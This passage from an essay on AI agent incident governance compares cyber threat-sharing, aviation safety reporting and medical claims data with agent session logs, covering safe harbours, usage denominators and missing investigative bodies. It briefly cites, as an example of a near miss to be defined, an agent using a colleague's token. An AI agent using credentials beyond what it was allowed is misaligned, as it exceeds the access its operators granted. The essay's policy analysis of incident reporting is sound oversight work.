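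Many organisations signed up to receive information through the exchange, but by mid-2018 only six outside the federal government were contributing any. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators shared there fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing. The legal protection was also unreliable, since Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in late 2025.

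These figures do not prove that the law failed. Companies also share through industry groups and security firms, and nobody has a full count of that sharing. The law may also have led some lawyers to approve sharing they would otherwise have blocked. But if fear of lawsuits had been the main obstacle, the government's exchange should have attracted more contributors. Companies still had to spend staff time on sharing, and they got the feed whether or not they contributed.

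The protection was also for information about attackers, which is less embarrassing to share than a company's own mistakes. A safe harbour for agent incidents would have to cover admissions such as leaving a powerful token in a readable file. Without one, companies may write less down. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies expecting litigation sometimes deliberately keep fewer records of cyber incidents.

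Some evidence suggests that legal duties to report incidents improve security. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general. The threat of having to report may have made companies more careful. The study measured harm to consumers, not how much companies shared, so it doesn't show whether duties or protections produce more information.

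### How agents differ from aircraft and medical claims

| | Airline flights | Medical claims | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record contains | Mostly measurements, such as altitude and speed | Standard codes for diagnoses and treatments | Mostly free text, plus some structured metadata |
| Who produces it | Licensed airlines | Insurers and licensed providers | Anyone with a computer |
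| Denominator | Flights or flight hours | Patients or days of treatment | Sessions or tasks, which deployers and providers rarely publish |
| How fast the technology changes | Aircraft types fly for decades | Many medicines stay in use for decades | Models and tools can change every month |
| Who investigates | NTSB | FDA and manufacturers | No dedicated body |

The standard report form proposed in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* has fields for the model's name and version, its intended and actual use, how autonomously it was working and which outside tools it could use. But a form covers only the incidents that someone reports. To count failures across ordinary sessions, as ASIAS can with flight data, someone would still have to turn the logs' free text into consistent labels.

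Total use, the denominator of an incident rate, is also harder to measure for AI. Regulators already know how many flights airlines operate, but somebody would have to estimate AI use separately from harm, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends. No group of 41 deployers would cover 99% of agent use, but a handful of model providers handle much of the traffic to hosted models and could publish usage totals.

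AI also has fewer institutions to support sharing than aviation does. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases span many industries and lack the specialist investigators that aviation has. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

The FAA could offer pilots something valuable because it controlled their licences. An engineer who runs a coding agent has no licence to lose, and the company mainly fears lawsuits and lost customers. An AI regulator's promise not to impose fines would do little to reduce either risk. Access to other companies' figures might be a better incentive to share, particularly for small deployers that rarely see a failure themselves.

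The comparison with aviation is stronger in other respects. Many companies run the same model, just as many airlines fly the same approach. Agent logs also resemble flight recorders, because software can record a session whether or not the engineer notices a mistake or wants to admit it. However, the FAA had automatic records of thousands of close encounters near Washington but no standard definition of when two aircraft were too close. Deployers would need to agree on similar definitions for agents, such as when using a colleague's token counts as a near miss.
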